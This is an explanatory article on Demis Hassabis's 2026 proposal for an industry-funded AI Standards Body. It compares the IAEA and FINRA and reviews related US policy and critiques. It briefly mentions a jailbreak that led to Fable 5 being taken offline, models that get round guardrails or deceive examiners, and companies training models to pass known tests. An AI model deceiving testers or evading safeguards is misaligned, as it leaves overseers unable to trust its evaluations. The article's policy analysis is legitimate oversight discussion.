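# Demis Hassabis's AGI watchdog proposal and his step back from leading Google DeepMind in 2026

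## Who Hassabis is, and how the IAEA and FINRA work

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a new American organisation, which he called a Standards Body, to test the most capable AI models before their makers release them (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On 5 August he gave up that post and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that in the weeks before the change he had discussed an independent safety body with US officials and the heads of other AI laboratories. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Journal's story, *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), he compared the body in those talks to the International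 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

Hassabis began by programming AI for games, studied computer science at Cambridge and then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. In 2020 its AlphaFold 2 program solved the fifty-year-old biology problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind later used the program to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. He also co-founded Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to look for new drugs, and he signed the July essay as chief executive of both companies.

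He has long said that his aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses one possible test for AGI, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the July essay, Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", which is why he wanted the Standards Body soon.

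A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. The proposal uses the term more narrowly, for models that pass set thresholds on benchmarks (standardised tests of ability) that the Standards Body would choose and update. In pre-release testing, someone outside the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, before the developer releases it. AI companies already run such checks on their own models, and the proposal would add an outside examiner, who would receive the model up to 30 days before release.

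The proposed Standards Body has been compared to two existing institutions, on evidence of very different quality. In the essay, Hassabis wrote that it could be "much like" the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American body that regulates brokerage firms. He did not mention the IAEA there. He also used FINRA as the model in his interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, published the same day. Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) labeled the plan of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the "IAEA for AI" and Hassabis's the "FINRA for AI". The link between the Standards Body and the IAEA rests on the Journal's unnamed sources, who were describing private conversations. Hassabis did not answer the paper's request for comment. 凤凰网 also does not indicate which feature of the IAEA he had in mind, and the agency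 has several that would lead to quite different AI watchdogs.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, as IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016) describes it. Governments founded it, only states can join it, and their delegates vote on its budget. 凤凰网 incorrectly calls it a non-governmental watchdog.

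The idea for the IAEA came from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved the agency's founding treaty, its Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. According to the IAEA's *History*, the agency's mission from the start was both to promote nuclear technology for peaceful ends and to control it, so that help given for a power station or a hospital does not end up in a weapon. A state that accepted inspection could expect materials, equipment and expertise in return, which matters for the comparison with AI.

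To join the IAEA, a state needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 governments, and then the approval of the General Conference, where every member has one vote. Timor-Leste went through these steps in September 2026, according to 央视新闻's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster. IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), dated 24 November, lists 182 member states, including Timor-Leste. North Korea is one of the few states that are not members. Members share the running costs on a scale based on the one for UN contributions. Some seats on the Board go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

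Under its Statute, the IAEA applies safeguards, its term for checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, to its own projects and wherever states request them. Membership alone does not open a country's nuclear plants to inspectors. Most requests result from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which has 191 parties and requires those without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency.

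What a state signs depends on what kind of state it is. The IAEA's booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (2024) sets out the main types:

- A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the treaty have to conclude one.
- An item-specific agreement covers only the material and facilities that it lists. Three states outside the treaty have these.
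- A voluntary offer agreement is for the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Each offers some or all of its civilian facilities, and the agency picks from among those.

The most capable nuclear powers therefore face the lightest inspection. An AI watchdog built on Hassabis's plan would instead examine only the field's leaders.

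The booklet compares the routine work to auditing a bank. A state first declares what nuclear material it holds, where it keeps it and how its facilities are designed. Inspectors then visit, compare the facility's books with the declaration, and check that the material is there by counting items, weighing them and measuring their radiation. They put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work. In Vienna, analysts compare all this with satellite images and published information. Once a year the agency reports its conclusions about each state to the Board.

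In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, which cost €162 million from its regular budget and €28 million from extra contributions. It had 848 safeguards staff, including over 275 inspectors, to cover 190 states with safeguards agreements in force. The agency is small for the job it does, and it manages because most of what it looks for is physical. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the agency has a fixed figure for roughly how much of it could make a bomb.

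In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly inside the nuclear programme it had declared. This exposed a serious gap in the system, because the agency was good at checking declared material but poorly equipped to find anything else. In response, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, an optional agreement under which a state reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. By mid-2024 the protocol was in force in 142 states. The agency can conclude that all nuclear material in those states stayed in peaceful use, whereas for states with only a comprehensive agreement it can conclude this only about declared material.

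When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to fix the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still doesn't act, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The agency cannot fine a government or shut a reactor, so any stronger measures are up to the Security Council or individual states.

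Formal findings of this kind are rare. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022. That figure probably reflects how hard it is to get governments to vote for such a finding as much as how well states behave.

The procedure was slowest in Iran's case. The agency spent years asking about uranium traces at sites Iran never declared before the Board found the country in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board referred the case to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Murphy thought concrete action was unlikely because Russia and China voted against the referral and hold vetoes on the Council. Almost all safeguards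 work in Iran had already stopped on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The agency estimated that before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It is unclear how much survived.

### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

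FINRA polices the American firms and individuals who sell shares, bonds and other securities to the public. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes it as a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. Such bodies usually answer to a government agency, which for FINRA is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets.

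The arrangement goes back to the Depression. Congress set up the SEC in 1934, but many dealers traded outside the stock exchanges, and policing them directly would have taken a much larger agency. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers and dealers register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. FINRA was formed in 2007, when that association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

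Membership in FINRA is effectively compulsory, even though it is called a "self-regulatory" organization. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the American public to belong to a registered association, and in practice that association is FINRA. Individual brokers also have to register and pass its examinations. A firm can resign, but it then loses the right to do most of its business.

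Members also pay all of FINRA's costs. FINRA charges firms according to their revenue, number of registered staff and trading, and collects further fees for registrations and examinations. It gets no money from the federal budget, so it avoids yearly fights over appropriations. But it depends on the firms it regulates for its income, which is the obvious worry about copying the model for AI. FINRA tries to address this worry through rules that give governors from outside the industry more seats on its board than governors from inside it.

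FINRA's staff and board develop new rules, often after consulting the industry. FINRA then files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment and usually has to approve it before it takes effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it inspects FINRA.

FINRA sends examiners into firms to enforce the rules, visiting more often where it sees more risk. They check whether a firm has enough capital, how it treats its customers and whether managers supervise their staff. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) also lists settling disputes and monitoring markets daily for manipulation and insider trading among FINRA's jobs. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it can order members to hand over records and give testimony, and it can expel those who refuse.

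If staff find a violation, the firm or broker may settle. Otherwise the case goes to a hearing panel, whose decision can be appealed within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Penalties range from a censure or fine to suspension or expulsion. Expulsion is severe because the law requires firms to be members to do business. FINRA cannot imprison anyone, and it refers suspected crimes to the authorities who can.

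### The two side by side

| | IAEA | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | States, 182 of them in November 2026 | Firms that deal in securities with the US public, and their registered staff |
| Who pays | Member governments | Member firms |
| Source of authority | An international treaty, plus the safeguards agreement each state signs | A US law of 1938, under SEC supervision |
| What inspectors examine | Nuclear material, facilities and records | Firms' finances, conduct, records and trading |
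| What follows a breach | A report to the Security Council, loss of assistance, suspension of membership rights | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business |

FINRA and the IAEA differ most in what happens when someone refuses to comply. FINRA has government backing and controls access to a market its members need. The IAEA has no equivalent control, so a state that shuts out inspectors can continue for as long as it can bear the diplomatic and military consequences. Hassabis's published plan closely follows FINRA on this point. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later frontier models, including those from foreign laboratories, would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the US market.

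A laboratory that did not want American customers could ignore the Standards Body. The IAEA is a more natural comparison here because its inspectors work in rival countries, which no American self-regulatory organisation could expect to do. Hassabis wrote in the essay that the US effort should be a starting point for shared international standards, so he may well have meant FINRA as the model for the first stage and the IAEA for a later one. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the essay with the Journal's report.

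The IAEA and FINRA mainly monitor activity that is already under way, although the IAEA also checks the design of nuclear facilities and FINRA vets firms before admitting them. The Standards Body is meant for pre-release testing, which is closer to the certification of a new aircraft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from the first day.

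## What led to the proposal, 2014 to June 2026

Hassabis has wanted people outside the company to have a say over powerful AI since he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. He and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Google set one up but never published its members' names. Elon Musk was a member, and the board met in 2015 at his rocket company, SpaceX. It does not seem to have met again. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk came away thinking the exercise was worthless. In December 2015, Musk helped found OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's main rivals.

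The founders then asked Google for stronger oversight. According to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, they proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google and three from outside. The outside members would settle disagreements between the two companies. The founders also proposed to spin DeepMind out of Google, with a legal structure closer to a non-profit's.

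The founders got neither. Google ended the talks in 2021, as the Wall Street Journal reported that May, and left ethical review to a council made up mostly of its own executives. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist because it had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google had written off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. Google was paying for the research and expected to use the results, so it probably saw little reason to give power to a board that could outvote it. The founders could rely only on Google's 2014 promise, which no law or regulator backed.

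### Appeals to governments

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. By then he was running one of the companies an outside body would need to watch, and he made his public appeals mainly to governments.

In October 2023, shortly before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in the UK, Hassabis described to the Guardian how international oversight could grow. Governments would start with something like the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science. He hoped they would eventually add a CERN for AI safety, modeled on the jointly funded European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. One day there might also be an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. Hassabis had thus made the comparison publicly nearly three years before the Journal's sources reported it in August 2026, which makes their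 account easier to believe.

In his 2023 sketch, Hassabis did not explain what inspectors would look for in a model, who would give them the right to look, or what would happen to a company that failed. The easiest part of the sketch more or less came about when governments backed an International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025. The UK and the US also each set up an institute to test models. Nobody built the shared laboratory or the inspectorate.

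Hassabis sounded less hopeful after the Paris summit of February 2025. The US and the UK had refused to sign its communiqué on AI safety, which critics already thought too weak because it contained no enforceable commitments. He told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach, citing climate change as a discouraging precedent. He still insisted that the rules had to be international, because otherwise nations would compete with each other, and he wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to take part. This was much the same as what he had asked for in 2023, but he had no specific plan for bringing these groups together.

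In Paris he also raised a problem that would be very hard for an AI version of the IAEA to solve. Hassabis supports open-source software, and Google has published many of its inventions, but he asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing a general technology once it is freely available. Unlike uranium, a downloadable model is very easy to copy, so inspectors would have little left to control after its release. That is a reason to test models before release, as he later proposed.

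At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined it. He said he thought he would, though he objected to slowing down alone. Requiring every country to join would let any one of them prevent the pause, and governments had no agreed way to check that the others had stopped.

Introducing a talk by Hassabis at Stanford, McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis feared a "race to the bottom" among the top AI laboratories and wanted regulation that could keep pace with them. A race among companies is easier to deal with than a race among nations. Most of the leading laboratories are American or American-owned, so the US government could set rules for them without a treaty. Until that spring, though, it had shown little wish to do so.

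### Washington steps in

The government already had an office that tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, ten weeks before Hassabis proposed a new body to test models, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company.

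By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often give its staff versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can see what a model can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These details come from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The arrangement showed that outside testing before release was practical and that competing companies would accept it. But participation was voluntary, and CAISI had no power to stop a release.

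Concern about AI-assisted hacking changed the mood in Washington. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which criminals could use to attack important computer networks. Some of Trump's allies resented the warning. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". But Sacks conceded that there was some truth in it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

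The White House was ready to sign an executive order on the subject in late May and had invited leading AI executives, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. In the order, which is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It was to work as follows:

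- The agencies develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability, and the head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of helping the operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences.

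The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The definition depends only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

Trump wrote into the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory system of licences, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. The voluntary first stage of Hassabis's July plan, which had the same 30-day maximum, would have fitted fairly easily with the order Trump had just signed. The compulsory stage would have needed another legal basis.

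### Two models held back

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took a frontier model off the market anyway. It used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may buy or use. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had released Fable 5 widely that week but had limited Mythos 5, a more advanced system, to a small circle because of its hacking ability. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

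The directive did not explain the danger. Anthropic gathered from conversations with officials that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring this of every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

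Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer of Facebook, reached a similar view after looking at an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risk that other public models did not also pose, and he told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

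The case also exposed a weakness in voluntary testing, because nobody had settled in advance how much resistance to attack was enough. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a broad range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had done roughly what a cautious regulator would ask, and it still lost the model within days. Anthropic said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

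The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after first restoring access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Fable became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the directive. In a letter to Anthropic, seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Other developers could have learned little from these statements about how to avoid similar controls.

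On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but at the government's request released it only to a small group of customers. AP reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that there were about 20 of them and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days before the announcement.

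OpenAI rated the model below its highest level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limited launch as the quickest way to a general one, but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases" and was working on one with the administration under the June order.

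By the end of June, two of the largest American AI companies had publicly asked for a more predictable process than a Friday letter or a phone call with the commerce secretary. They disagreed about how much power the government should have, but both now had a practical reason to accept a standing body with known rules. An American body would also avoid the need for Chinese consent, which had been the obstacle to everything Hassabis had asked for since 2023.

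### The FINRA idea before July

Officials and companies had ended both restrictions through informal negotiations. Mark Thomas, a recent graduate of Harvard Law School, wrote on 30 July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that neither the developers nor the government seemed to think this improvised approach was working. He was not neutral, because he had already proposed an alternative. On 29 April, while still a student, he had published *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calling for a self-regulatory organisation for AI modelled on FINRA. Hassabis proposed one eleven weeks later.

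Thomas first argued that a company that spends more time on safety releases its models later, loses customers to competitors and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He pointed out that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on testing and that Anthropic had recently dropped a safety commitment on new releases. Anthropic had explained that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". If every company had to follow the same rules, none would lose out by being careful. But competitors who agree to slow down can break antitrust law, so Congress would have to give them an exemption, as it has in finance.

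He had other reasons for preferring an industry body to an ordinary agency. The companies know far more than officials about how they train and test their models, and civil service pay makes it hard for the government to hire people who could close that gap. The technology also changes faster than Congress or the courts can react. Because the worst harms might be irreversible, someone has to check a model before its release instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

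In his scheme, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join the self-regulatory organisation. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, could take on that role. By his account, every major American laboratory except xAI belonged to the Forum. The organisation would write the rules, charge its members fees and pay market salaries, but the agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. Major rules would go through public comment, while small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once and the agency could suspend them later.

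In Thomas's example of how this would work, a laboratory's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The laboratory must then run specified further safety tests and hand over the results before it deploys the model. If the results are poor, it must fix the problem or hold the model back. If it deploys the model without finishing the process, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law, and the agency can go to court if the Forum does nothing.

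Thomas also compared his plan with the alternatives. He thought the threat of lawsuits would not restrain the laboratories enough, because a company that caused a catastrophe would be unable to pay for it, whatever a court decided. Insurance has a similar limit, since American nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million and the government covers losses above that. A Californian bill, SB 813, would give AI companies some protection from liability if independent organisations verified them. Thomas objected that companies could decline to take part, so the bill would not end the race between them.

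The most obvious objection to Thomas's plan is that the industry would end up controlling its regulator. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI version might have a dozen, each rich and politically powerful. Thomas accepted that this concentrates power and called for independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervisor willing to step in. He also argued that a handful of companies is easier to watch than thousands, among which a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. This is only half convincing, because OpenAI and Google are easy to find and the worry is that they would bend the rules in the open. Thomas seems to have shared some of this concern. In April he wanted to give each member a board seat, but by July he preferred to have members elect a smaller number of industry representatives, with independent directors in the majority.

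He was also optimistic about Congress. He thought the industry and safety advocates could make a deal that gave the industry a single federal law in place of differing state laws and gave safety advocates enforceable rules. Neither side had been able to get what it wanted alone, but that had been true for some time and no law had resulted.

Google took up the idea in June. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, introduced the company's policy paper on the 25th, while Fable was offline and a day before the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 (Walker's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026)). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would pay for and a federal agency would oversee. Google listed FINRA among its models and linked to Thomas's April article. Anthropic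 and OpenAI published their own frameworks that month, but Thomas credits only Google with adopting the FINRA structure.

Among Google's other models, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation is a close match, as it sets binding standards for the power grid under a federal regulator. Others fit less well, such as the American Medical Association, which is a membership body for doctors. State medical boards, not the association, license doctors and can take their licences away.

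A company would have to join the FARO once it had developed a frontier model. Google proposed to define frontier models at first by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which other regulations already use. Google thought this was a poor measure of danger, so the FARO or NIST would soon replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and some of its staff could hold security clearances. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury and Energy Departments as possible supervisors but did not choose one.

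At first the FARO would mostly check paperwork. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, stating which risks it looks for and how it handles them. Once a year a professional auditor would check whether the developer had followed that framework, let it correct any problems before finalising the report, and send the report to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest that it had kept to its framework and tested the model properly. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had standards to apply.

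This is a fairly weak form of control, because a company could pass every audit by writing itself an undemanding framework. Walker's post described the audits as voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the binding rules of FINRA and the paper's other models. Google wanted to leave early access to the most dangerous AI models with the government, under Trump's order of 2 June, and have the FARO complement that access. Less than three weeks later, Hassabis proposed that the industry body do the testing itself.

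Google also hoped that foreign governments would sign reciprocal agreements with the United States, so that a model the FARO had verified would count as verified abroad. An American body could then lead to the international rules that Hassabis had said in Paris were essential, although Americans would write the first draft. How much of the paper came from him is unclear. Google wrote that the paper drew on Google DeepMind's work on governing frontier AI, so Hassabis and the paper may have influenced each other.

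## What Hassabis proposed on 14 July 2026, and the objections to it

Only about half of Hassabis's short essay describes the Standards Body, and the rest explains why he wanted one. He argued that companies and countries are in a race and that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems if they took enough time, but he thought they were not doing so. He wanted the United States to take the first step because of its economic and technical strength. He left out much of what a law would need, and over the next few weeks lawyers, policy researchers and journalists pointed out the gaps and suggested ways to fill them.

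### The board and the money

Hassabis suggested either a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA or a partnership between government and industry, in both cases under federal oversight. The board would include leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download. He did not name a supervising agency or say how many seats each group would get. In his interview with Axios, he said that independent members should be in the majority. This was an important addition, because the essay alone would allow companies to hold most of the board's votes. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, serving alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world.

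Industry would probably provide most of the Standards Body's funding. The body would need a lot of money to compete with AI companies for staff and to pay for the computing for large-scale testing. Thomas put the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far above civil service pay.

The companies would therefore be paying the people who decide whether their products are safe. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has faced similar complaints, and Kahn (2026) collected some of them for Fortune in *A FINRA for AI?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were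 so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply with the rules.

The most concrete evidence in Kahn's article comes from SLCG Economic Consulting. FINRA did not label any brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although the label was meant to warn investors about high-risk firms. SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may have an interest in finding bad brokers, but even a much more lenient reviewer might have expected FINRA to find at least one.

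FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas, so the independent majority Hassabis described to Axios would not by itself settle the matter. Nguyen and colleagues also mention the risk of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

Changing who pays might help more. Thomas would charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no AI developer could threaten to withhold its share. Google also sells computing power, so the charge would reduce its influence without removing it. Nguyen and colleagues would go further, letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but allowing only money from outside the industry to pay for deciding what "safe" means. They did not say who would provide that money.

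Thomas also disagreed with Hassabis about who should sit on the board. Staff would write the rules and run the tests, while the board would approve rules and settle disputes. He therefore thought political skill and experience of standing up to companies mattered more for board members than a Turing Award, and he preferred someone like an activist investor to an eminent professor.

### Which models count

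Any organisation whose model passed the benchmark thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab". The Standards Body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, secure its computer systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety and security research. Less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis expected companies to want the designation for its prestige. A newcomer looking for investors might want it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little need to prove that they are at the frontier. Once testing became compulsory, the designation would also bring costs and delays, so a company might prefer a model that scored just below the threshold.

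Most rival proposals start with the amount of computing used to train a model. Thomas, like Google in June, proposed starting with a threshold of 10^26 operations and wanted a test of ability later. Computing is easier to define than danger, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it has become a worse guide to what a model can do. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research institute Epoch AI, explains that pre-training, the first stage of training, took 90–99% of the computing when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now improve their models in many other ways, such as training them to reason or to imitate other models, and the rules often don't count the computing this takes.

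Anthropic provided evidence of this on 4 December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan credited better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

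In the same post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discussed another possible yardstick. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested using it to set common limits. Kaplan thought it useful for research but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, because it doesn't account for later training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet according to Radar Digital they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. This supports Hassabis's decision to judge finished models by what they can do.

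Most benchmarks also saturate within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The best models get nearly everything right, so the scores no longer tell them apart. The Standards Body would have to keep raising its thresholds, or ordinary startups would soon cross them. But if the definition of "frontier" simply followed the leaders, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could become exempt once better models appeared, even though it was still just as dangerous. The Standards Body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each serious danger and a moving one for general ability.

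Thomas objected to letting the industry's own organisation draw this line. Membership decides who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, so the established companies would have an interest in drawing it in their own favour. He would give the job to the supervising agency. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy made the same point in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Hassabis could let the agency draw the line and keep the rest of his plan.

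### What the examiners would test

Hassabis wanted scientific tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. For tests that bear on national security, the Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, which already do classified research. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, would undergo further tests. Examiners would look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. They would also check that the developer puts digital watermarks in AI-generated images and that the model writes out its reasoning in words people can read.

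The Standards Body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first, and replace any that had become too easy. It would start by designing them with the Frontier Labs, which know the models best. Later it would write its own and keep them secret until use. These "held-out" tests matter because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis also wanted to encourage independent auditors, who would help run the assessments and develop new ones.

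He did not explain what a model would have to do to pass. A test of hacking ability shows how dangerous a model could be, but the same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws. Failing models for high ability would mean the best ones could never be released. If good safeguards were enough to pass, someone would have to decide how hard they should be to break. The government and Anthropic had not agreed on this in June, when officials forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak.

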